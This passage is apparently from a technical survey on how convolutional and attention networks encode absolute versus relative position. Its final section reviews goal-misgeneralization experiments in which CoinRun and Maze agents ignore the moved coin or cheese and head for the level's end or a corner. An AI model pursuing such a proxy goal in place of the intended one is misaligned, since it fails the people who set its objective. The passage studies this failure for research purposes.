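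Both strides and borders matter in full-sized classifiers. Kayhan and van Gemert tested a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pairs of shifted versions of the same picture, and it gave the same answer for both 86.4% of the time. Full convolution raised this to 88.4%, blurring the feature maps before subsampling raised it to 88.3%, and doing both raised it to 90.0%. A small network in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) had zero padding and global average pooling but no strides above 1. Its prediction stayed the same for only 85% of one-pixel shifts. The changes must come from the borders, although the shift also cut a strip off each picture.

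### Flattening and coordinate channels

Let $h_c(u)$ be the value of channel $c$ at cell $u$ in the final feature maps, which have $N$ cells each. Leaving out constant terms, unit $i$ of the next layer computes one of the following:

$$z_i = \sum_c \sum_u W_{i,c,u}\, h_c(u) \quad \text{(flattening)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_c A_{i,c}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_u h_c(u) \quad \text{(global average pooling)}$$

The pooled version is the special case $W_{i,c,u} = A_{i,c}/N$, in which all cells of a channel share one weight. A flattening network can therefore express everything the pooled network can, as well as rules that treat the same object differently in different places.

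Flattening also affects how a network responds to an object in a new place. Each training update changes $W_{i,c,u}$ in proportion to $h_c(u)$. If a channel responds only to cheese and the cheese is always in the top right corner, the channel is zero everywhere else, so the weights for the other cells receive no updates and keep their random starting values. When the cheese moves, the policy's response depends on those untrained weights. With pooling, the same trained weight applies wherever the cheese is. Real channels often respond to several things, so the weights for the other cells are rarely left completely untrained.

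Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, trained networks to report the coordinates of one white pixel in a 64 by 64 image. A convolutional network with fully connected layers at the end was accurate to within half a pixel on average when the test positions were scattered among the training positions. But when training left out one quarter of the image, the same design failed completely in that quarter.

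Their solution, CoordConv, adds two channels to a layer's input. One contains each cell's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With a filter that covers a single cell, the output at row $r$ and column $q$ is

$$y(r,q) = \sum_c w_c\, x_c(r,q) + \alpha r + \beta q$$

If training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution, so CoordConv makes absolute position easy to use but does not force the network to use it. A CoordConv network with only 900 parameters solved the coordinate task even for the missing quarter. In the reverse task, painting the pixel at given coordinates, the best ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on scattered test positions after more than an hour of training, while the CoordConv network reached 100% in 10 to 20 seconds.

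The benefit depended on the task. Adding one CoordConv layer made no significant difference to photograph classification. Across nine Atari games, it raised the scores of agents trained with one method in six, made little difference in two and slightly lowered the score in one. With another training method, Liu and colleagues noticed no immediate difference. They measured scores, so the results do not show whether the agents became more likely to pursue places as goals.

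Explicit coordinates may add little if padding already supplies positional information. Lu and Tian (2026), in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*, describe a drone controller that proposes a flight path for each of many viewing directions, using the same output layer for all of them. They originally expressed each direction's inputs and outputs in its own coordinates, which served as a positional encoding. Removing this step did not noticeably reduce performance, which they attribute to zero padding. This explanation is plausible, but they give no figures and did not test it by comparing the result with an unpadded network.

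### Probing image classifiers for position

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's features while the network's weights stay fixed. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, probed VGG16 and ResNet-152, two classifiers trained to label ImageNet photographs. The probe was a single 3 by 3 convolutional layer without padding. Its target was a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the probe could not derive it from what the picture showed. The probe's scores are rank correlations between its output and the target, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

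| Input to the probe | Photographs | Plain white image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 features | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Features from VGG16's first stage alone scored 0.10 and those from its fifth stage alone scored 0.66, which is consistent with information about the edges spreading inward layer by layer. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the combined score from 0.74 to 0.38. Because the weights were trained with padding, removing it may also have damaged other features, in which case the comparison exaggerates the role of padding.

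Islam, Kowal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) by training a separate five-layer network for each type of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular, 0.22 with replicate, 0.21 with reflect and 0.20 with no padding. They suggest that circular padding came second because joining opposite edges of a photograph creates a visible seam. Zero padding thus provided the most position information, but the networks without it still had some.

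The training task also affects how much position information a network retains. In the 2020 experiments, the correlation was 0.98 for a VGG network trained to label every pixel of an image and 0.74 for the ordinary classifier. If the same holds for agents, an agent whose reward depends on place should retain more position information than one with the same architecture whose reward does not.

These results are compatible with the failures that Liu and colleagues found, because a high correlation requires only rough information about position, while their tasks required precise coordinates.

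Edge effects can reach the whole image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square, surrounded the square with a black border, and trained networks to distinguish the corners. A ResNet-18 could still do this when the border was 128 pixels wide. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and a network can detect an edge only where some receptive field reaches it. A network with receptive fields of only 33 by 33 pixels failed when the photographs were far from the image's edge.

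### Position after global average pooling

A convolutional network can retain information about position even after global average pooling, which leaves one number per channel. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The network ended in global average pooling, with one channel for each cell, and was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. A network can do this by making one channel respond only to objects in the top left, another only to objects in the centre, and so on.

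To check that the channels carried the position, the researchers shuffled them at random after pooling and added a final layer that had to use the shuffled values. Location accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid fell to 21.4%, compared with about 2% for guessing. Object recognition fell much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%. Reflect and replicate padding gave similar results, so switching to one of them is not enough to remove position information from a pooled network. Because these networks had learned to report location, the experiment shows that position information can survive pooling, but not how much of it an ordinary pooled network retains.

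Alabau-Bosque and colleagues made a comparison closer to ordinary use. They took a VGG-16 network that classified photographs into 160 categories and replaced its fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single output layer. Shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction lowered the original network's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points and the pooled network's by 6.

Training can reduce the remaining sensitivity to shifts. Islam and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the pooled features of two crops of the same picture. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the share of pictures that the network labeled the same way after a shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy.

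### The IMPALA encoder

Most work on Procgen uses an encoder named after IMPALA, a 2018 reinforcement learning system. The encoder has three blocks, each with a convolutional layer, max pooling with stride 2, and then two pairs of convolutional layers. Each pair's output is added to its input. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes.

| Part | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 64 × 64 pixels, 3 colours | none |
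| Block 1 | 32 × 32 cells, 16 channels | 9,728 |
| Block 2 | 16 × 16 cells, 32 channels | 41,632 |
| Block 3 | 8 × 8 cells, 32 channels | 46,240 |
| Flattening | 2,048 numbers | none |
| Fully connected layer | 256 numbers | 524,544 |
| Actor and critic | 15 action scores and 1 value | 4,112 |

According to Trumpp and colleagues, the fully connected layer contains 83.76% of the network's 626,256 parameters. The encoder uses zero padding and a total stride of 8, so each of the 64 cells in a final feature map corresponds to a region of about 8 by 8 pixels on the screen. The encoder then flattens these maps, which gives an agent easy access to absolute position on the screen.

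Global average pooling would reduce the 2,048 numbers to 32 and the fully connected layer to 8,448 parameters. The whole network would shrink to 110,160 parameters, less than a fifth of its original size. If an agent with pooling behaves differently, the cause could be its weaker access to position or its much smaller size.

### Why the relation must come before pooling

A pooled network also has to work out where the cheese is relative to the mouse at an earlier stage. Put the mouse at $m$ and the cheese at $c$ on a plain background, and ignore edges and strides. Suppose they are so far apart that no receptive field contains both. Each channel's feature map is then a sum of separate effects:

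$$h(u) = h_0 + p(u - m) + q(u - c)$$

Here $h_0$ is the response to the background, $p$ is the change that the mouse causes around itself, and $q$ is the change that the cheese causes. The average over all $N$ cells is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_u h(u) = h_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_d p(d) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_d q(d)$$

The result does not depend on $m$ or $c$. The policy receives the same features whether the cheese is to the left or right of the mouse, so it cannot head towards the cheese. But if one receptive field contains both the mouse and the cheese, a channel can respond to "cheese to the right of the mouse", and that response remains after the averaging.

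A network that flattens its feature maps can compare the positions later. If the weights on the cheese channel increase from left to right and the weights on the mouse channel decrease by the same amounts, the weighted sum of the two channels is positive when the cheese is to the right of the mouse and negative when it is to the left. The same layer can also use the mouse's position alone, which is enough for a place goal.

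In the IMPALA encoder, with 3 by 3 filters and pooling windows, the final receptive fields are 141 pixels wide. Each covers the whole 64-pixel screen, so a pooled version can in principle represent the relation between mouse and cheese at any distance. This relation may be harder to learn at long distances, because pixels near the rim of a receptive field usually have less influence. For example, two layers of the three-ones filter give the five cells they cover weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Every receptive field also includes the screen's edges, so pooling doesn't rule out place goals in this encoder, though it makes them harder to express.

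### Readable position and used position

A successful probe shows that the features contain information about position, but the layers that compute the output may not use it. Testing whether they do requires changing the position without changing the correct answer.

Kayhan and van Gemert ran such a test with small red and green blocks on a black image. The networks had to decide whether red was to the left of green. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when it was on the right, so vertical position predicted the answer as well as left-right order did. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it. The networks had four convolutional layers and global max pooling, and differed only in how they treated the borders. The figures are averages over ten runs.

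| Border treatment | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

An accuracy of 8.4% on a choice between two answers means that the zero-padded networks mostly relied on position in the image when it conflicted with the relation, despite the pooling. With circular padding or full convolution, reversing the arrangement made no difference. The design closely resembles training a mouse with the cheese always in one corner, and here the architecture determined which of two equally successful rules the network learned. But these networks were classifiers trained on labelled images, and an agent learning from its own actions and rewards might learn a different rule.

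For agents, Trumpp and colleagues measured translation sensitivity as

$$S(v) = \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid T_v s) - \pi(a \mid s) \right|$$

One experiment used BigFish, a game in which the player eats smaller fish, and shifted the player and the other fish together against a stationary background. The action probabilities changed much more with an encoder that flattens its feature maps than with one that uses global average pooling. Global max pooling reduced this sensitivity less than global average pooling did, and so did averaging each map down to 2 by 2 cells, which keeps some information about position.

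This shows that the flattening policy's actions depend on position, which a probe could not show, but not that the policy was pursuing a place. The actions could also have changed because a fish near the edge of the screen has fewer ways to escape, or because the shifted scene was unlike anything in training.

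## Theory and grid tasks: how attention and positional encodings set the frame of reference

Convolutional networks pick up absolute position as a side effect of padding, strides and flattening. Transformers, the attention networks behind language models and many robot policies, start with no information about position, so the designer has to add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each input element lies. The form of this encoding determines whether the network relates an element to the frame of the image or to the other elements. Most experiments on this choice use supervised learning, in which the network trains on grid puzzles with known answers. These experiments test what a network can represent and learn, but not which goal a network would learn from a reward.

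### Attention as an operation on a set

Self-attention updates each element of the input with information from all the elements. An element can be a patch of an image, a cell of a grid or a whole object. Let $x_i$ be the list of numbers that describes element $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. The output for element $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

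$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is high when the query of element $i$ matches the key of element $j$. For example, if the mouse's query matches the cheese's key, the mouse's output is mostly information about the cheese.

Both sums run over all elements, so the order of the elements doesn't matter. If two elements swap places in the list, their outputs swap and the others stay the same, so the average over all outputs doesn't change. On the 25-cell board, the mouse and the cheese can be arranged in 600 ways, but each arrangement is the same set of one mouse cell, one cheese cell and 23 empty cells. A policy that averages the outputs can therefore detect that there is cheese but not on which side, and it has the same action probabilities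 in all 600 arrangements.

Recognising photographs depends less on how their parts are arranged. *SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024) removed the positional encoding from a vision transformer that sorted small photographs into ten categories, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the standard vision transformer, also found a large gap between models with and without an encoding, but little or no difference between kinds of encoding.

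### Absolute, relative and rotary encodings

An absolute encoding adds a list of numbers $e(p_i)$ for the position $p_i$ to the element's content. With $M = W_q^\top W_k$, the score becomes a sum of four terms:

$$(x_i + e(p_i))^\top M (x_j + e(p_j)) = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M e(p_j) + e(p_i)^\top M x_j + e(p_i)^\top M e(p_j)$$

The first term depends only on content, so it can direct the mouse's attention to cheese wherever it is. The second lets the mouse attend to a particular cell whatever is in it. Shifting the scene does not change the first term but generally changes the other three.

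A relative encoding leaves the content as it is and adds a number to the score that depends on the offset between the two elements:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + b(p_j - p_i)$$

If every position shifts by $v$, the offset is $(p_j + v) - (p_i + v) = p_j - p_i$, so the score stays the same. ALiBi, a simple encoding of this kind, subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from the score.

Rotary encoding turns the query and the key through angles proportional to their positions. With $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$,

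$$(R(\theta p_i) q_i)^\top (R(\theta p_j) k_j) = q_i^\top R(\theta(p_j - p_i))\, k_j$$

Only the difference between the angles remains, so the score again depends on content and offset. Real networks rotate many pairs of numbers at different rates. For images, the axial version rotates some pairs by column and the others by row.

For example, suppose the mouse is in column 2 and the cheese is in column 5, and both then shift one column to the right. For the absolute and relative encodings, the mouse and the cheese each have content 1, and all weights are 1. The absolute encoding adds the column number, and the relative one subtracts half the distance. For the rotary encoding, the query and key are arrows of length 1 that start out pointing the same way and then turn 20 degrees per column.

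| Encoding | Score at columns 2 and 5 | Score at columns 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | (1 + 2) × (1 + 5) = 18 | (1 + 3) × (1 + 6) = 28 |
| Relative | 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |
| Rotary | cos(100° − 40°) = 0.5 | cos(120° − 60°) = 0.5 |

An absolute encoding does not force the scores to depend on place. Many transformers use sinusoidal encodings, which describe a position by the sines and cosines of several angles. Since $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a - b)$, suitable weights make the last of the four terms depend only on the offset. A learned encoding, a table with a separately trained entry for every position, has no such relation built in.

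### What each encoding makes easy

Suppose the only elements are the mouse, the cheese and the bowl, and the policy averages their outputs before picking an action. The table lists which of the mouse's rules some setting of the weights can produce from every starting position.

| Encoding | Go to an unmarked cell | Go just right of the bowl | Go to the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
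| Absolute | yes | yes | yes |
| Relative or rotary, with direction | no | yes | yes |
| Relative, distance only | no | no | no |

The last row follows because mirroring a scene moves the cheese to the other side but preserves the distances between elements. The policy must therefore go left with the same probability in both scenes, so it cannot head for the cheese in both. "Always go right" remains possible in every row.

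An absolute encoding can express all three rules, but it can also fit a relative rule separately at each position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested this by training a small transformer to output the symbol from three positions earlier at each position in a sequence. The training sequences had at most 16 symbols. On sequences of 48 symbols, the network with rotary encodings was 100% accurate, and the one with learned absolute encodings was 37% accurate. The absolute network remained accurate at the positions it had trained on, which make up a third of the longer sequence. In effect, it had learned separate rules such as "at position 9, copy position 6", while the rotary network had learned the single rule "copy the symbol three positions back". Both solutions fit the training data, and the encoding determined which one the network learned. The task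 used one-dimensional sequences and supplied correct answers, so it differs considerably from that of an agent learning to seek a place or a landmark.

### How absolute position returns

The scores of a relative encoding contain no absolute position, but a network can recover it from the edges of an image. For example, the input might be a row of identical cells and one additional element without a position, such as the summary element that many vision transformers use. If each cell gives equal weight only to itself, its immediate neighbours and the summary element, an inner cell gives the summary element a quarter of its weight, while an end cell, which has only one neighbour, gives it a third. The outputs at the ends therefore differ from the others, and later layers can spread this information inward, as convolutional layers do with zero padding. Without the summary element, every weighted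 average would be the same because the cells are identical.

*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) found absolute position information in a trained network that uses rotary encoding. The researchers trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two image encoders that learn without labels. They tested the probes on microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. Probes on DINOv2, which uses learned absolute positions, explained at least 80% of the variation in position. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, but its features also depended on position. Position became easier to read in DINOv3's deeper layers, whereas in DINOv2 it was strongest at the start. Several other vision transformers, including ones trained with labels, had much less position information, so the training task matters as well as the encoding.

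To reduce the effect, Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced both encodings with one based only on distance, measured as if opposite edges of the image were joined, and trained the networks further. The new features contained less information about position. But they also blanked the four most position-dependent channels during this training, so the encoding may not account for the whole reduction.

Flattening the outputs also makes absolute position available, whatever the encoding.

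### Patches and whole objects

The calculation for shifts assumes that each element moves intact, but image patches often do not. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that cutting an image into a grid of patches is a convolution with a large stride, so it breaks shift symmetry. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a Procgen screen has 64 elements, and a mouse that filled one patch may lie across two after a shift of 3 pixels.

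Some vision transformers restrict attention to windows of neighbouring patches, or merge patches between layers. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) explains that these steps add further grids to the original patch grid. A shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which patches can exchange information. Relative encodings also lose their shift symmetry if the image wraps round, because a patch that leaves on the right and returns on the left has a new offset from all the others.

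Using one element per object avoids the problem, since the input can list each object's exact coordinates. *MAST* (2025) treats each member of a team of agents as one element, and its rotary attention weights depend only on the displacement between two members. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its agent a set of objects with absolute coordinates, and adds the same random shift to all the coordinates each time to keep the agent from memorising places. The shift doesn't change the offsets between objects, so a network with an absolute encoding has to rely on those offsets.

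### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, made this a supervised task by training a separate network for each of 400 puzzles, on about a million generated examples per puzzle. They treated each cell as one element and counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

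An ordinary vision transformer, which numbered the cells in reading order and learned an encoding for each number, solved 18% of the test grids. Li and colleagues then padded all grids to the same two-dimensional size, marked their borders, and gave each cell sinusoidal encodings of its row and column. This raised the share to 66%. Their full model, ViTARC, reached 75% with three more components:

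- a relative encoding that adjusts scores by distance, at different rates for cells earlier and later in reading order
- an object-based encoding that adds an object's number to the row and column of its cells
- trained weights that set the balance between position and colour

They removed these components one at a time on a sample of 100 puzzles.

| Network | Test grids solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 16.0% |
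| With two-dimensional layout and positions | 67.3% |
| Full ViTARC | 78.8% |
| Full, without relative encoding | 60.8% |
| Full, without object-based encoding | 75.4% |
| Full, without trained balance | 73.0% |

The relative encoding matters most here, but the loss of 18 points exaggerates its value. The object's number takes up part of the absolute encoding and leaves less room for row and column. Without the relative encoding to compensate, the network did worse than a simpler one that had neither object numbers nor the relative encoding. The relative encoding helps because neighbouring cells have very similar absolute encodings. Without it, the network confused cells just inside a region with cells of the same colour just outside it.

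The object-based encoding improved results on 42 of the 100 puzzles and worsened them on 38. On one puzzle, it raised the share of grids solved from 2% to 100%. On another, the network with two-dimensional positions solved 2% of the grids. Adding the relative encoding raised this to 27%, adding the object-based encoding raised it to 66%, and adding both raised it to 92%. A separate image-processing program, rather than the network, found the objects' outlines and numbered them, so the designer had already decided what counts as one object. An agent with this input could more easily learn a goal about objects, but only for objects that the program separates correctly.

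The form of the absolute encoding also made a large difference. On ten puzzles, replacing the sinusoidal row and column encodings with a learned table lowered the average from 73% to 40%, even with a million examples per puzzle. In eight of the ten, position had more weight than colour after training.

### Reading order and two dimensions

Numbering a grid's cells in reading order puts horizontal neighbours close together in the sequence and vertical neighbours far apart. In *The role of positional encodings in the ARC benchmark*, Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025) tested how this affects CodeT5+, a language model whose relative encoding favours nearby elements. They trained one copy to draw a line between two cells of the same colour at opposite ends of a row, and another on the same examples turned by 90 degrees, so that the lines ran along columns. The model did considerably better with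 rows. Its performance with columns improved significantly when they changed the encoding to favour the relevant cells. The encoding therefore made the same relation easier to learn along one axis than the other. A similar bias in an agent could affect which relative or direction goals it learns, but this experiment did not measure goals.

Reading order can also hide a relation completely. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) considers a grid whose opposite edges join. A cell's right neighbour is usually the next one in reading order, but for the last cell of a row it is the first cell of the same row. An encoding that contains only offsets in reading order cannot distinguish the two cases, but either absolute positions or rotary encoding by row and column can.

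Costa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on ARC puzzles. Two-dimensional sinusoidal position encodings beat one-dimensional ones at every model size. With 10,000 examples per puzzle, the two-dimensional encodings also beat rotary and learned encodings, but with 100,000 the rotary encoding was slightly ahead. More data therefore partly made up for a less suitable encoding.

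Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a single network on 400 puzzles and then adapted it to each new puzzle from its few examples, which is closer to ARC's original purpose. Replacing one-dimensional positional encodings with two-dimensional absolute encodings, and then with two-dimensional rotary ones, raised accuracy from 26.8% to 43.0%. The rest of the improvement, to 54.5%, came from larger patches and from training on shifted and enlarged copies of the grids, with random shifts contributing 2.9 points. In the finished system, switching from two-dimensional back to one-dimensional rotary encoding lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. A convolutional network of similar size reached 47.5%.

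Two papers from 2026 suggest that the advantage of two-dimensional positional encodings can disappear. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) compared learned encodings of row and column with a learned encoding of sequence position on board-rearrangement puzzles. The largest models solved nearly the same share of puzzles with either encoding. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) implemented two-dimensional rotary encoding for ARC but kept the one-dimensional version in its final models. In both cases the test puzzles resembled the training data, so a network could learn the geometry from examples.

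### Larger grids

Differences between encodings matter more when test grids are larger than training grids. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about a million parameters to move, rotate or otherwise transform objects on a grid. Training grids measured 10 to 15 cells per side and test grids 16 to 20. The "grid transformer" combines components from ViTARC, including object-based positions, with a modified positional encoding. The table shows the share of grids that each network got completely right, including in two tests that changed something other than grid size.

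| What changed in the test | Learned absolute positions: familiar | Same: changed | Grid transformer: familiar | Same: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger grids | 82.0% | 2.1% | 98.0% | 77.0% |
| More objects | 98.4% | 78.9% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Larger objects | 57.6% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 26.6% |

The network with learned absolute positions did fairly well with additional objects, but its accuracy collapsed on larger grids, as would be expected if its position table had no trained entries for the new positions. The grid transformer kept most of its accuracy on larger grids but was hardly better than the other network on larger objects, so its advantage on larger grids probably comes from how it handles position. The comparison changes several components at once, so it cannot show how much the encoding contributed.

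### Mazes written as text

Navigation is closer to the mouse's task, but a transformer may receive the maze as text, in which case positional encoding marks places in the text rather than in the maze. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) wrote each maze as a list of connections between cells, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest path. The cells' coordinates are part of the text's content, so shifting the whole maze changes that content but not the text positions that the rotary encoding marks. Rotary encoding therefore provides no symmetry under shifts of the maze.

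Nolte and colleagues mainly compared training objectives. A transformer with 8 million parameters trained to predict the next element found the correct path in 20.6% of new mazes of 20 by 20 cells. One trained to fill in arbitrary missing parts of the text solved all of them. On mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the rates were 18.8% and 93.8%.

They varied the numerical precision of the encoding but did not compare different kinds of encoding. When they calculated the rotary angles with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, accuracy on the largest mazes fell from 93.8% to 40%. In a smaller test, the less precise network generally followed the right route but skipped some cells and repeated others. A network can therefore have the right destination and still fail to reach it because its positions are imprecise. The text always names the destination, so these mazes cannot test which goal a network would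 infer from reward.

### Reinforcement learning with attention

No reinforcement learning study appears to vary only the spatial encoding of an attention network. Studies of agents have mostly varied how the network encodes time. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared learned encodings, sinusoidal encodings and no encoding for the order of past observations. Omitting the encoding made little difference in some tasks but led to poor performance in another. *Think Before You Act* (2023) compared three ways of numbering the steps of an episode in a gridworld, and one of them lowered an agent's performance by 16% on a hard task. Neither comparison affects whether the agent represents the goal's location in absolute or relative terms.

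*Advanced deep-reinforcement-learning methods for flow control* (2024) varies spatial information by adding absolute position to observations centred on each agent, but its policy is not an attention network.

In the closest study, Weissenbacher and colleagues replaced the positional encoding with tables of trained weights. Pairs of patches share a weight if they have the same kind of spatial relation, such as the same distance. In a gridworld where the agent must cross lava to reach a green square, their network did better than both an ordinary vision transformer and a convolutional network when the goal was in positions that had not occurred in training. On four Procgen games, its average score on new levels was 49.1% of the possible range, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary transformer and 30.4% for a convolutional network of similar size.

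The encoding may not account for all of these gains, because the new network also applies attention among pixels in small neighbourhoods, which the researchers found important for its performance. The ordinary transformer also had about three times as many weights, and they suspect that it needed different training settings. In the photograph test, where they changed less, the new method reached 80% accuracy and the ordinary encoding 76%. For the moved goals they measured reward, which doesn't show whether an agent that failed went to the goal's old position or got lost.

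## Behavioural tests: moving the goal after training

When an agent misses a moved goal, researchers have to watch where it goes to find out whether it is lost or heading somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues were the first to do this for goal misgeneralization, and others have since repeated their experiments with different networks, levels and baselines. These tests measure the agent's goal directly, but none varies only the network.

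### The coin at the end of the level

For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used the IMPALA encoder without memory, so the agent chose each action from a single image. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In every level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. The agent was rewarded only for touching the coin, which ended the level.

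In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from other random seeds did the same. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early post about the project, reports that a CoinRun network trained and published by other researchers also ignored the coin. Jacob Hilton noted in a comment on the post that this network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test changed more than the coin's position.

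The failure might mean that the network could not learn to seek the coin. To check this, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end, by about two thirds according to adamShimi, another commenter on the post. Larger shares reduced this further. The architecture therefore allowed the agent to learn to seek the coin, but the original levels had never rewarded this over running right.

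### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the right end and compared it with a simple policy that randomly alternates between running right, jumping right, and moving down and right. They also tested their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

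| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing two candidate goals at once | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the right candidate | 71.70% |

ACE first collects images from 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward. It then constructs two reward functions that both fit the original training, in this case one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person can pick between them by looking at one example image for each. The agent then trains on the changed levels with the chosen function as its reward.

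The standard agent's 59% success rate was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, so it is much weaker evidence of a partly learned object goal than it would be if the baseline were zero. The best ACE agent gained more than four times as much. With 50,000 test levels, chance would produce differences of only a few tenths of a point, so it cannot explain the standard agent's gain. Armstrong and colleagues attribute that gain to skill, since the trained agent avoids monsters and lava that stop the random policy. In one level they describe, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

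A baseline with the same skill would separate the two explanations. The simplest one is the same agent in the same levels with an invisible coin, which gives the coin's effect on the agent as

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{hit} \mid \text{coin visible}) - \Pr(\text{hit} \mid \text{coin invisible})$$

Shah and colleagues ran this comparison with agents from ten random seeds and found nearly identical rewards in both cases, so $\Delta$ was close to zero. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, even after training only with the coin at the end, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Armstrong and colleagues note that their baseline differs from this one, so the scores are not directly comparable.

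### How far the coin has to move in training

Shah and colleagues varied the range of the coin's positions instead of the share of levels with a random coin. In each training run, they placed the coin at random between a starting point and the right end of the level, and they varied that starting point across runs in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

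This range was narrow, but the coin was often away from the wall. If the positions 80%, 90% and 100% were equally likely, the coin was before the end of the level in two thirds of the training levels. In those levels, an agent that ignored the coin could jump over it and lose the reward.

Their network also had a convolutional encoder, but it included a memory layer and they trained it with a different algorithm, V-MPO. It failed in the same way as the network without memory when the coin was fixed at the end. The failure therefore occurs with more than one network and training method, although two convolutional networks are a very small sample of architectures.

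### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues used Maze for a similar test of position and a separate test of colour against shape. In the position test, they put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they later put the cheese in a random place, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner itself no longer always led to the cheese.

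A two-stage rule could explain this behaviour. The agent would first go to the upper right and then head for any cheese nearby. It would lose little reward in training because the cheese in those levels is always in that area. Such an agent would have learned to seek the cheese, but only within that area.

The camera may help explain why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun. It follows the agent, so a response to the coin learned in the last fifth of the level carries over to the rest. In Maze the camera is fixed, so the network's response to cheese in the lower left depends on weights, after the flattening step, that training never adjusted to cheese. This explanation is speculative because the two experiments also differ in game, network and training method.

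The corner test also doesn't show whether the agent learned a place or a direction. jbkjr and Langosco originally described both the Maze and CoinRun agents as having learned a simple rule about actions, such as "move right". The 2022 paper instead describes the Maze agent's proxy as a location. adamShimi commented that reaching the corner of a maze is considerably more complex than always moving right, because the walls force detours. But an agent that generally prefers passages leading up and right, and has learned to get around dead ends, would reach the same corner. A test maze that extends beyond the old corner could distinguish these rules.

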